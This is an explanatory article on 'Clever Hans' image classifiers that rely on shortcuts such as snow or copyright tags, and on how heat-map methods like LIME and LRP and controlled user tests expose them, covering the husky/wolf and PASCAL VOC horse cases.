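# Heat maps that exposed Clever Hans classifiers: the famous cases and the controlled tests

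## Clever Hans, shortcuts and heat maps

An image classifier is a program, or model, that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wolf" or "pneumonia". Instead of writing rules for choosing the label, engineers collect many correctly labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers mostly match. A model trained this way can give right answers for a wrong reason. It may call an animal a wolf because there is snow behind it, or a horse because a photographer's copyright tag is in the corner of the picture. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans classifier, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in 1904.

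A few published cases made the problem well known. Researchers marked the parts of a picture that counted most towards the model's answer, and the marks fell on the snow or the tag instead of the animal. These marked pictures, usually called heat maps, have had a reputation as debugging tools ever since. Experiments on whether the maps help people find a shortcut they don't already know about have mostly given less encouraging results.

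### The horse

*Clever Hans* (1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes a horse whose owner, the former mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years educating him. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof and seemed to add and multiply, spell words, know the calendar and pick the wrong note out of a chord. Strangers got correct answers while von Osten was away, so a simple trick looked unlikely. On 12 September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, reported finding no tricks.

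Pfungst conducted the decisive tests that autumn, between 13 October and 29 November, with the psychologist Carl Stumpf. (The exposure is often dated to 1907, when the book came out in German.) In one series the horse had to tap the number on a card. He got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 when nobody present knew it. The two kinds of trial alternated, so a tired or uncooperative horse could not explain the failures. In another series Hans wore large blinders. He got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 out of 35 when he could not.

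An earlier pair of blinders was too small, so in 39 of 108 trials the observers could not decide whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans had not seen the questioner, which made it appear that the horse needed no visual sign.

Hans watched the questioner's head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to look at the hoof, then jerked their heads up slightly when Hans's taps reached the right number. They did not know they were doing this. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and got 20. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind had the same result.

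This was a controlled, blinded experiment. It was controlled because the experimenters changed one condition, the questioner's knowledge or the horse's view, and compared the answers with and without the change. It was blinded because the person who might leak the answer did not know it. The commission had mostly relied on watching, but even spectators who had since learned what kind of movement to expect repeatedly said they could see none. Researchers on animal behaviour took the lesson seriously. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* reports that some of them built special apparatus to minimise contact between animal and experimenter.

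### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

The head jerk was a shortcut for Hans. In machine learning, a shortcut is an input feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no proper connection to the task. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no bearing on the patient's age, but if it appears on the films of all the younger children and on no others, a model can estimate age from the tag instead of the bones. The paper calls such a feature a "spurious signal"; other papers use "artefact" or "confounder".

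Some shortcuts reflect real correlations in the world, and others come from how the data was collected. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates both with a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a watery background predicts the label anywhere. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures predicts the label only in that collection. What counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. A habitat classifier should use the background, so relying on the bird would be a shortcut.

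Engineers normally check a classifier by setting aside some of their labelled pictures before training and counting how many of them the finished model gets right. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the held-out pictures come from the same source and contain the shortcut too. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons as a toy example. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when they broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing because it had learned position instead of shape.

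At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The three rules give the same answer on every picture from that source, so no score computed from the answers can distinguish them, even if more such pictures are added. Real shortcuts usually match the correct label less perfectly, but the problem remains. If a tag agrees with the correct label in 95% of the pictures, a model that reads only the tag scores 95%, and most people would take that for competence. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that the pictures used for choosing between models often share the flaw, so scores stay high until deployment. The same problem occurs outside images. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites a result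 in which a classifier identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy on one collection, using only the silent stretches.

Testing on data from another source helps only if that source lacks the shortcut. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined this for programs that answer questions about a text. The study trained new models on the outside collections that people use as independent tests, then measured how far accuracy dropped once the shortcuts were unavailable. For two of the collections, the drop was about five times as large as for a model trained on SQuAD, a standard collection. Even models trained on the better collections relied significantly on three or four of the seven shortcuts examined.

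### Heat maps and edit tests

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributes to one output of the model. Some methods cover or blur a small patch of a picture and record how much the output changes. Others use calculus to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. A heat map, or saliency map, shows these scores as colours over the picture.

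Suppose a fruit packer wants a classifier for bruised apples, and the worker who photographs the bruised ones always leaves a blue sticker in the corner of the tray. A very simple model adds up points for "bruised" and gives that answer when the total passes 0.5. For one bruised apple, the attribution scores are 0.1 for the dark patch on the skin and 0.8 for the sticker, so the heat map colours the corner strongly and the apple only faintly. The model is always right on test photographs from the same worker. If someone peels off the sticker and rephotographs the apple, the total drops to 0.1 and the answer becomes "sound".

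Peeling off the sticker is an edit test, which adds or removes the suspected shortcut to see whether the prediction changes. In this toy model the heat map already contains the result of the edit, because the scores add up. In modern networks features interact, so no single set of scores captures everything, and different methods can give different maps for the same model. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model that had learned to answer "automobile" whenever a white square appeared in the corner. When the square was present, the brightest point of a basic saliency map fell on that corner in 96% of pictures, and that of Grad-CAM, a method that produces smoother and coarser maps, in 100%. On pictures without the square, the figures were 56% and 92%. The textbook presents this as a point in favour of Grad-CAM, but a user who didn't know about the square would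 have seen a bright patch over an empty corner and had to guess what it meant.

A heat map shows a location, and the viewer infers the cause. A viewer might conclude from a bright corner that the classifier uses the sticker, but a shadow or the colour of the tray would also fit the map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, showed how this inference can go wrong with a program that plays the video game Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The map was bright around a gap in the wall, which fitted the popular idea that such programs learn to aim for gaps. The researchers then reflected the wall so that the gap was on the other side. The bright region should have moved with the gap if the idea were right, but it did not.

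They also surveyed 11 papers on game-playing and similar programs and found 46 claims that rested on saliency maps. Only 3 of these claims came with any further experimental evidence, and for one of them that evidence was more maps from more runs of the game. They advised treating a map as a source of hypotheses and testing each hypothesis by intervening. This seems right for image classifiers too, where the intervention is often easy. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for instance, pasted the patch that served as a shortcut for "dog" into pictures of ships, to see how many ships the model would then call dogs.

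Adebayo and colleagues turn the edit test into a number, which they call the spurious score. For a shortcut that goes with class *j*,

spurious score = P(model answers *j* after adding the shortcut | it did not answer *j* before).

The calculation uses only pictures that initially lack the shortcut. A score near 1 means that adding the shortcut nearly always changes the answer to *j*, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does.

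Edit tests also have weaknesses. A clumsy edit changes more than the feature being tested. Painting a grey box over a sticker produces a picture unlike any in the training data, and the prediction may change because of the box. More importantly, someone has to think of the sticker before anyone can remove it. The best reason for wanting a good heat map is that it could suggest what to test.

### Four tasks that people run together

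The claim that heat maps "help people find shortcuts" can refer to several tasks, and evidence about one is of little use for judging the others.

Confirming a suspected shortcut is the easiest task. The user already suspects the sticker, picks photographs that contain it and checks whether the map highlights the corner. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map must be for the class associated with the shortcut, so the user needs to know, or guess, that stickers go with "bruised". A user who knows this much could also run the edit test directly.

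Noticing an unsuspected shortcut is much harder, because the user has no particular idea of what to look for. Some of the pictures must happen to contain the shortcut, and the user must then see that the bright region is odd and work out what in it matters. For some shortcuts this may be impossible by eye, since a heat map helps little if the highlighted pixels look ordinary. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images although human experts could not perceive the signal.

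Predicting the model's answers on new images is yet another task. Someone may know that the classifier uses the sticker and still not know what it will answer for a badly bruised apple without one, since that depends on how much weight the model gives the bruise. Conversely, someone who has seen enough of the model's answers may predict the next one well without a heat map.

The decision to deploy a model depends partly on things a heat map doesn't show, such as how much harm a mistake would do and whether the stickers will still be there next year. People can notice a shortcut and still reasonably accept the model, or reject it out of general distrust without noticing one. If a study records only willingness to deploy, for example on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", researchers need further evidence, such as participants' written reasons, to conclude that they saw the shortcut.

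### What a controlled user test needs

To test whether heat maps help people with any of these tasks, experimenters need a model whose shortcut they know for certain. Otherwise, they can't tell whether participants' answers are right. They usually plant the shortcut, for instance by pasting a tag onto all the training pictures of one class, and then use an edit test to check that the model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its spurious score was above 0.85 for one of their planted signals.

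The test also needs a sound model for comparison, and the experimenters have to check that it does not use the planted shortcut. If every model in the study were faulty, a participant could get full marks by distrusting them all. Adebayo and colleagues called their comparison model "normal" and required a score below 0.1 for every planted signal and every class.

A test also needs a control group that sees the model's predictions with no explanation or an uninformative one. People can sometimes work out a shortcut from the mistakes alone, for example when a model calls every dog on snow a wolf. Without a control group, researchers would credit the heat map for that discovery.

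Finally, the participants must not know the answer. Pfungst kept the number on the card from the questioner for the same reason. If someone in the experiment already knows the answer, success may come from that knowledge and not from the ability being tested. A person who has heard about the snow will see snow in the map. Adebayo and colleagues learned still more by randomly assigning people to hear about possible shortcuts or to hear nothing, because the difference between the groups measures the effect of the hint.

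Such a test has two rates to count. The hit rate is the share of Clever Hans classifiers that participants correctly judge to rely on a shortcut, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models that they wrongly judge to rely on one. Suppose there are ten models of each kind. People with heat maps flag eight of the faulty models and six of the sound ones, while the control group flags three and one. The maps raise the hit rate from 30% to 80%, but they also raise the false alarm rate from 10% to 60%, so the gap between the two rates is 20 percentage points in both groups. In this example, the maps make people more suspicious but no better at telling a faulty model from a sound one.

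## The husky and wolf classifier that looked at snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad classifier that called animals wolves because of the snow around them. It appears in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, a popular attribution method. They asked 27 graduate students what they thought of the classifier before and after showing them heat maps. Far more students mentioned the snow after seeing the maps, and chance doesn't plausibly explain the increase. But the test had no control group and no sound model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the maps.

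### How LIME makes a heat map

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is "local" because it explains one answer at a time. It is "model-agnostic" because it only feeds pictures to the model and records the answers, without needing access to the model's inner workings.

1. Divide the picture into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, known as superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the picture. In each copy, switch off a random selection of patches by painting them grey.
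3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of "wolf".
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts these probabilities from the list of patches left on. The formula adds up one weight per patch and can use only a few patches. Copies that closely resemble the original count most in the fit.
5. Show the patches with the largest positive weights and grey out the rest.

Suppose a photograph of a husky has only three patches: the dog, the trees and the snow. The model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90. The probability is 0.85 with the dog greyed out, still 0.90 with the trees greyed out, and only 0.05 with the snow greyed out. Weights of 0.85 for the snow, 0.05 for the dog and 0 for the trees reproduce all four numbers, so LIME would highlight the snow. Real photographs have more patches, often dozens, so trying every combination is impractical and LIME uses a random sample of combinations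 instead.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the fitting step as an optimisation problem:

ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

The original picture is *x*, and *f* is the model. *G* is the set of candidate formulas, which for LIME's heat maps are weighted sums of patches, and ξ(*x*) is the winning formula. *L* measures how badly a formula *g* imitates the model near *x*:

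*L*(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy is written both as a picture, *z*, and as a list of ones and zeros, *z*′, with a 1 for every patch left on. *f*(*z*) is the model's probability for the copy, *g*(*z*′) is the formula's prediction, and the squared difference is the error. The factor π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) gives less weight to errors on distant copies. *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the factor shrinks as *D* grows. The factor is 1 for an unaltered copy, about 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.02 at 2σ.

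The last term, Ω(*g*), penalises complexity, since people can't take in a formula with hundreds of weights. For pictures, Ω is zero if the formula uses at most *K* patches and infinite if it uses more, which rules out longer formulas. Finding the exact best formula would take too long, so LIME picks *K* patches with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak weights to exactly zero, and then fits the weights of those patches by least squares. In 2016, explaining one answer from Google's image network Inception took about ten minutes.

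LIME can explain a prediction only as a sum of contributions from image patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain the label. The sum can also be misleading when the contributions of different patches overlap. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, ran LIME on a husky photograph that Inception v3 labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. With only the top-ranked patch visible, the probability was still 77%. The second patch had a weight of about 0.3, but uncovering it as well raised the probability by only 4 percentage points.

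### A model built to fail

Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They wanted to imitate the misleading patterns that data collection often creates by accident.

They ran these photographs through the first stages of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained on other images, and took the output of an early layer. Such layers mostly detect simple local patterns such as edges and colours. They trained only a logistic regression on this output, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Because the features were simple and snow perfectly matched the label "wolf", the classifier was likely to become a snow detector.

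They then looked at the model's predictions on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They say they trained the bad classifier intentionally, to find out whether people could detect the problem. This is a strength in a user test, because the experimenters need to know the right answer. Adding snow to the same photographs or removing it would have been a firmer check, since photographs with snow can also differ from the others in other ways. The "wolf" predictions for light backgrounds also suggest that the model responded more to brightness low in the picture than to snow itself.

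Sokol and Flach later doubted whether the snow mattered as much as the famous heat map implied. They say LIME fills a switched-off patch with the patch's own average colour, which for snow is off-white, so the "hidden" snow still looks like snow. In their own test, the probability of "Eskimo dog" depended heavily on the fill. With only the top-ranked patch of their husky photograph visible, it was 9% when they painted the rest black and 77% when they used average colours.

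This is a fair warning about LIME, but it does little to undermine the 2016 case. Sokol and Flach tested a standard Inception v3, not the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained on 20 photographs. The error they describe would also tend to hide a snow detector rather than make another model look like one. If switching off the snow leaves something that looks like snow, the model's output hardly changes and LIME gives the snow too little weight.

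Van Busschbach (2023), a student at Utrecht University, tried to reproduce the maps in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* without the original photographs or settings, which Ribeiro and colleagues had not included in their paper. Van Busschbach also used 20 training photographs with snow only behind the wolves, but trained the logistic regression directly on pixel colours. For a wolf on snow and a husky on snow, the maps again highlighted mainly snow. They also highlighted a wolf's brown leg, perhaps because most of the wolf photographs had part of a brown wolf in roughly that spot. Someone who deliberately builds one shortcut into a small collection can easily add another by accident. The highlighted patches moved somewhat when van Busschbach changed the random seed or the fill colour, but the snow bias remained visible.

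For huskies without snow, the maps were empty. Greying out patches never added white to the picture, so the model labelled every copy "husky" and every weight came out as zero. Van Busschbach fitted the formula to the model's final labels, and using probabilities would probably have given some small weights. Even then, LIME works by removing parts of a picture, so it is poorly suited to showing that a model labelled a picture "husky" because it had no snow.

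### What the students saw

The 27 participants, who had not been told about the snow, had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose such people because the task requires some familiarity with misleading correlations.

They first saw ten photographs with the model's answers and no heat maps. The set was balanced, which presumably means five animals of each kind:

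| Photograph | Number | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 4 | wolf (right) |
| Husky without snow | 4 | husky (right) |
| Wolf without snow | 1 | husky (wrong) |
| Husky on snow | 1 | wolf (wrong) |

Only the two mistakes help show whether the model relied on the animal or the snow, because either would lead to the same answers on the other eight photographs. The snow accounts for all ten answers, while the animal accounts for only eight. A careful student could work out the shortcut from this set without a heat map.

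Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the photographs apart. The students then saw the same ten photographs with LIME maps and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the students' reasoning and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the model might be using.

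Before seeing the maps, 12 of the 27 students (44%) mentioned the snow, and afterwards 25 (93%) did. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 (37%) to 3 (11%).

The counts may understate the change because they record whether a student mentioned snow, not how certain the student was. Before seeing the maps, even the students who mentioned snow also speculated about other patterns. Ribeiro and colleagues report that students were much more certain afterwards.

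The totals also show that students could distrust the model without mentioning the snow, or mention the snow and still trust the model. Before seeing any maps, 17 students did not trust the model but only 12 mentioned the snow, so at least five had some other reason for their distrust. Afterwards, three students still trusted the model but only two failed to mention the snow, so at least one mentioned it and trusted the model anyway.

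### Whether chance could explain the result

Ribeiro and colleagues published no significance test. The p-values below are a fresh calculation from their totals and do not appear in their paper.

Because the same students answered twice, the suitable test is McNemar's, which counts only the students whose answers changed. If nothing systematic happened between the two rounds, a student who changed should be equally likely to change in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction.

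The calculation requires the number of students who changed in each direction. The paper gives only totals, but these limit the possibilities. The number of students who mentioned snow rose by 13, and only two did not mention it at the end, so at most two can have dropped it. If none did, 13 students changed, all towards snow, and the probability is 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.0002. The number who trusted the model fell by seven, and at most three students can have gained trust, since only three trusted it at the end.

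| Answer | Changed with the trend | Changed against it | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow | 13 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| | 14 | 1 | 0.001 |
| | 15 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Trusted the model | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |

Chance is a poor explanation for the change in how many students mentioned snow, however their individual answers changed. The evidence for a drop in trust could be fairly clear or only suggestive, depending on how many students switched each way. It's hard to see why a map of snow would make a student trust a model they had distrusted, so the true p-value is probably towards the lower end of the range, but only the individual answers could settle it.

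Ribeiro and colleagues warn that their sample was small but still conclude that the experiment demonstrates the usefulness of explanations. A bigger problem, at least for the snow result, is that all 27 students judged the same model, with the same shortcut, on the same ten photographs. Testing 270 students would give a more precise estimate of how people react to those maps, but the study would still cover only one shortcut.

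### What the design leaves open

A low p-value means that the answers changed systematically between the two rounds, but it does not identify the cause. The students had the maps in the second round, but they had also spent more time with the photographs and were answering the same questions again, which may have hinted that their first answers had missed something. Either the extra time or the repeated questions could have led students to mention the snow.

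A control group could have separated these effects by looking at the photographs twice without maps, or with randomly chosen patches highlighted. If the maps had no effect, at least 13 of the remaining 15 students would have had to notice the snow just from looking again. That seems unlikely, so the maps probably helped, but this experiment can't show by how much.

The experiment did not include a sound model, which makes the fall in trust harder to interpret. If LIME maps make classifiers in general look odd, trust would fall for good models too, and this experiment could not detect that. Elsewhere in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues show LIME maps for a more reasonable model. Inception had called an acoustic guitar electric, and the map highlighted the fretboard. They argue that such a map increases trust because the mistake is understandable. But they did not show the students a model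 like this, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the hit rate.

The choice of photographs also made the task easier than ordinary debugging. Two of the ten broke the link between snow and wolves, and snow is a large, familiar feature that is easy to name. If only 2% of someone's test photographs broke the link, a random set of ten would include no photographs that did about 82% of the time. The user might then see ten correct answers with bright patches on the snow, and have no mistakes to help them decide whether that was a fault.

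Ribeiro and colleagues knew that the choice of examples matters, so their paper includes a second method, SP-LIME, which selects a varied set of explanations for people to inspect. It favours features that explain many examples and avoids repetition. That is straightforward for text, where the same word appears in many documents, but a patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. They left choosing images for future work.

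Their text experiments come closer to a fair test in one way, because they include a better model. Two classifiers learned to sort messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", one from the original messages and the other from a version with many misleading words removed. On held-out messages from the same source, the first classifier was more accurate, at 94.0% against 88.6%. On web pages about religion, it scored only 57.3%, against 69.0% for the second.

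People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared explanations from both classifiers and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. According to Singh's talk slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, 89% of those who saw LIME explanations chose correctly. Being suspicious of classifiers in general would not have helped them, because they had to choose one of the two. But the experiment had no group without explanations, and choosing the better of two models is easier than judging whether a single model is sound.

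### How the story changed in retelling

Retellings of the wolf classifier story, even those close to its source, soon left out that the failure was deliberate. UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a short news item published that August by the University of California, Irvine, where Singh worked, describes a classifier that one of his students had made in a few hours and that "seemed to work—at first". The full article by UCI Applied Innovation calls the classifier "seemingly accurate" before revealing that it recognised snow. Neither mentions that the fault was intentional. Singh's slides also show the apparent success first ("Only 1 mistake!") and the snow detector later. This order works well in a talk because it lets the audience be fooled, but someone who hears only the story will probably think the fault was an accident.

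Later accounts generalized the result or gave the story a more dramatic ending. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites the experiment as showing that "current deep neural networks" distinguish wolves from huskies mainly by snow, but the experiment used one logistic regression trained on 20 chosen photographs. *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) describes a classifier that did extremely well on its training data and then "performed poorly when used in practice", although nobody had put the classifier into practice.

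These changes matter because the experiment is evidence about whether people can recognise a known fault in a heat map, not about how often such faults arise by accident. The researchers chose the photographs to create the fault, so LIME did not uncover a problem they had missed. Retellers who wanted an accidental shortcut could have used the religion messages in the same paper. The word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Ribeiro and colleagues add that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not work elsewhere.

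*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is an essay about a similar but much older story, in which an army trains a network to find tanks in photographs and later discovers that it has learned to recognise the weather. The essay collects decades of contradictory versions and finds no original source for the failure. It also corrects one retelling of the wolf story, which does have a source, and quotes that source's statement that the researchers trained the bad classifier intentionally. Some later writers have kept that detail. *Deep learning for studying drawing behavior*, a review article, calls the case a "purposely bad-designed experiment".

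## The horse classifier that read a copyright tag

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found that an image classifier was recognising some horse photographs by a copyright tag near the bottom left corner. The photographs came from a public collection that researchers had used for about eight years. A heat map led the team to the tag, and editing photographs confirmed that the tag could change the model's answer. Nobody had planted the shortcut, so the horse classifier is a better example of discovery than the wolf classifier, although the published accounts don't say how much searching the discovery took.

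Four years later the same group found another shortcut, in a model that had seemed sound. They had missed it when they read heat maps by eye, and noticed it only when a program sorted the maps into groups. More recent tests of this kind of sorting have had mixed results.

### The model and the photographs

The collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, has 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, including horses, boats and sofas. A photograph can belong to several categories, so a classifier gives it a separate score for each of the 20.

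Bach and colleagues compared two classifiers. One was a deep neural network. The other, which learned the tag, used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the textures in a picture as a long list of numbers:

1. Convert the photograph to greyscale and take many small, overlapping patches from it. Describe each patch by the strength and direction of the edges in it.
2. Compare each patch with 256 typical kinds of patch, which a program has worked out from the training photographs.
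3. For each kind, record how many patches resemble it, how they differ from it on average and how much they vary. These records form the Fisher vector.
4. Do this for eight regions (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters) and join the results into one list of over 300,000 numbers.
5. Multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. A high total means "horse". A standard training method, the linear support vector machine, sets the weights.

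The fourth step probably helped the model learn the tag. The bottom left quarter has its own numbers in the list, so training can give a large weight to lettering there without affecting the rest of the picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, blame this step together with the small size and low variety of the collection. (Sebastian Lapuschkin is the Sebastian Bach of the earlier paper.)

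The usual measure of success on this collection is average precision. It is calculated by ranking all the test photographs from highest to lowest horse score. Each photograph that really shows a horse gets a precision, which is the share of photographs up to and including that one that show horses. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If three photographs show horses and they rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is about 92%.

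| Category | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Average of all 20 | 59.99% | 72.12% |

Horses were the Fisher vector model's fourth-best category, and it nearly matched the network on them. From this table alone, sheep look like a bigger problem than horses. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the network had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC instead of the 2007 one.

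### How LRP divides up a score

Bach and colleagues made their heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method most of them had helped develop. Unlike LIME, LRP requires access to the model's internal calculations. It divides the final score among the numbers that produced it, then divides each of those shares among the numbers one step earlier, and so on back to the pixels.

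The basic principle is conservation, which means that no part of the score gets lost or added on the way:

Σ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's score for picture *x*, and *R*ₚ is the relevance of pixel *p*, meaning its share of that score. A pixel that counts against "horse" gets a negative share.

LRP also needs a rule for each division. Suppose one step of the calculation adds up two contributions, *z*₁ and *z*₂, to get *z*, and has relevance *R* to pass back. The epsilon rule gives input *i* the share

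*R*ᵢ = *R* · *z*ᵢ / (*z* + ε · sign(*z*))

where ε is zero or a positive number that the user chooses, and sign(*z*) is 1 if *z* is zero or more and −1 otherwise. An input that feeds several later steps adds up its shares from all of them. With *R* = 1, the rule gives these results:

| Contributions | Shares with ε = 0 | Shares with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.60 and 0.20 |
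| 3 and −2.9 | 30 and −29 | 2.73 and −2.64 |

With ε at zero, the shares in each row add up to exactly 1, as conservation requires. But in the second row the contributions almost cancel, so the rule divides by 0.1 and produces enormous shares. On a heat map, these two inputs would make everything else hard to see. Setting ε to 1 keeps the shares moderate, but then they add up to 0.80 in the first row and only 0.09 in the second.

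Fisher vectors contain both positive and negative numbers, so near-cancellation is a risk. Bach and colleagues compared several rules by scrambling regions of a picture, starting with the most relevant, and recording how quickly the score fell. A faster fall meant the map had better identified what the model was using. The epsilon rule with ε = 100 did best, so they used it even though it breaks conservation, which means the horse map is not an exact breakdown of the score.

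In the last step, from patches to pixels, they spread each patch's relevance evenly over the area it covers. This makes the Fisher vector maps coarse. A viewer can use them to find the relevant corner of a photograph, but has to look at the photograph itself to see what is there.

### From a bright corner to a copyright tag

On one horse photograph, the network's map marked the horse and its rider, while almost all the relevance on the Fisher vector map was in the bottom left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found a copyright tag. They then averaged the maps of a random sample of horse photographs, and the same corner was still bright.

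About 20% of the horse photographs in the collection had similar tags at the bottom or bottom left. The tagged pictures came from a single horse-themed website. The tags were in both the training and test photographs, so the test scores did not show that the classifier relied on them.

When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. Lapuschkin and colleagues later ran the opposite test. The model correctly detected no horse in an image of a sports car on a green meadow, but it did detect one after they pasted in the tag.

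The car test is the more convincing of the two. Erasing a tag can leave a smudge that changes the model's prediction, but it's hard to think of a similar alternative explanation for why the model classified a car as a horse with the tag added.

The published edits cover only a few pictures, though, and neither paper gives a rate like the spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues later used. The closest equivalent is a comparison of horse photographs with and without tags. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network. This suggests that the tagged photographs weren't easier in other ways, since the network should then have done better on them too.

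The tag cannot explain the model's whole score. A model that relied only on the tag would rank the tagged fifth of the horse photographs first and the rest at random, so its average precision would be far below 80%. The model must also have used other cues, including the surroundings. Many of the untagged photographs came from show-jumping events, and the heat maps for these often highlighted the hurdles.

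Heat maps can also add information that a comparison of scores lacks, as the photographs with hurdles show. Both models found horses more easily in these photographs, so judging by the scores alone, both seemed to rely on the hurdles. The heat maps suggest different reasons. The Fisher vector model's relevance fell on the hurdle, while the network's fell on the horse and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network did well because these photographs show horses from the front in mid-jump. That is plausible, but erasing the hurdles would test it better than reading more maps.

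Deciding which background features in a heat map count as faults also takes judgement. Bach and colleagues thought it made perfect sense for the Fisher vector model to use rails to recognise trains and tableware to recognise dining tables. They were more critical of its use of water to recognise boats, and the model misclassified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. But rails are as much a part of the background as water is. The copyright tag became famous partly because nobody would defend using it to recognise horses.

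### What the papers leave out

Neither paper reports how many heat maps the researchers read before they noticed the corner, or how many other odd-looking maps revealed no problem. Without those numbers, readers can't calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate. The tag may have been obvious from the first few horse maps, or it may have been the only useful lead among dozens.

The researchers were also unusually well placed to find the problem. Most of them had helped invent the heat-map method, and they could compare the classifier's map with a neural network's map of the same photograph. The contrast may have made the bright corner look suspicious, and someone checking a single classifier would not have had that comparison.

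Lapuschkin and colleagues stress that the tag went unnoticed for almost a decade. They take this as clear evidence that observing a model's behaviour is not enough, and say people would probably still not know about the tag without methods such as LRP. The delay does show that test scores had not exposed the problem. It is weaker evidence that people could not have found the tag by looking, because researchers usually train a model on a benchmark and report its score without examining the pictures. One in five horse photographs had the tag, so even a handful chosen at random would probably have included one. But a person who saw those few small letters might well have ignored them without the heat map to show that they mattered.

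### Sorting heat maps automatically

Reading maps one by one is slow, and a shortcut may affect only a few pictures. Bach and colleagues first tried to summarise the maps with a single number per category. PASCAL VOC includes hand-drawn boxes around the objects, so they divided the average positive relevance of the pixels outside the boxes by the average inside them. A ratio of 2 means that a background pixel counted twice as much as an object pixel. For the Fisher vector model, the ratio was especially high for boats and aeroplanes, where the model relied on water and sky. But the ratio doesn't show whether the relevant background is a tag or a meadow, and few image collections include such boxes.

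Lapuschkin and colleagues then introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heat maps. If a model has several ways of recognising a horse, each should produce its own kind of map.

1. Make an LRP map for every picture in the category.
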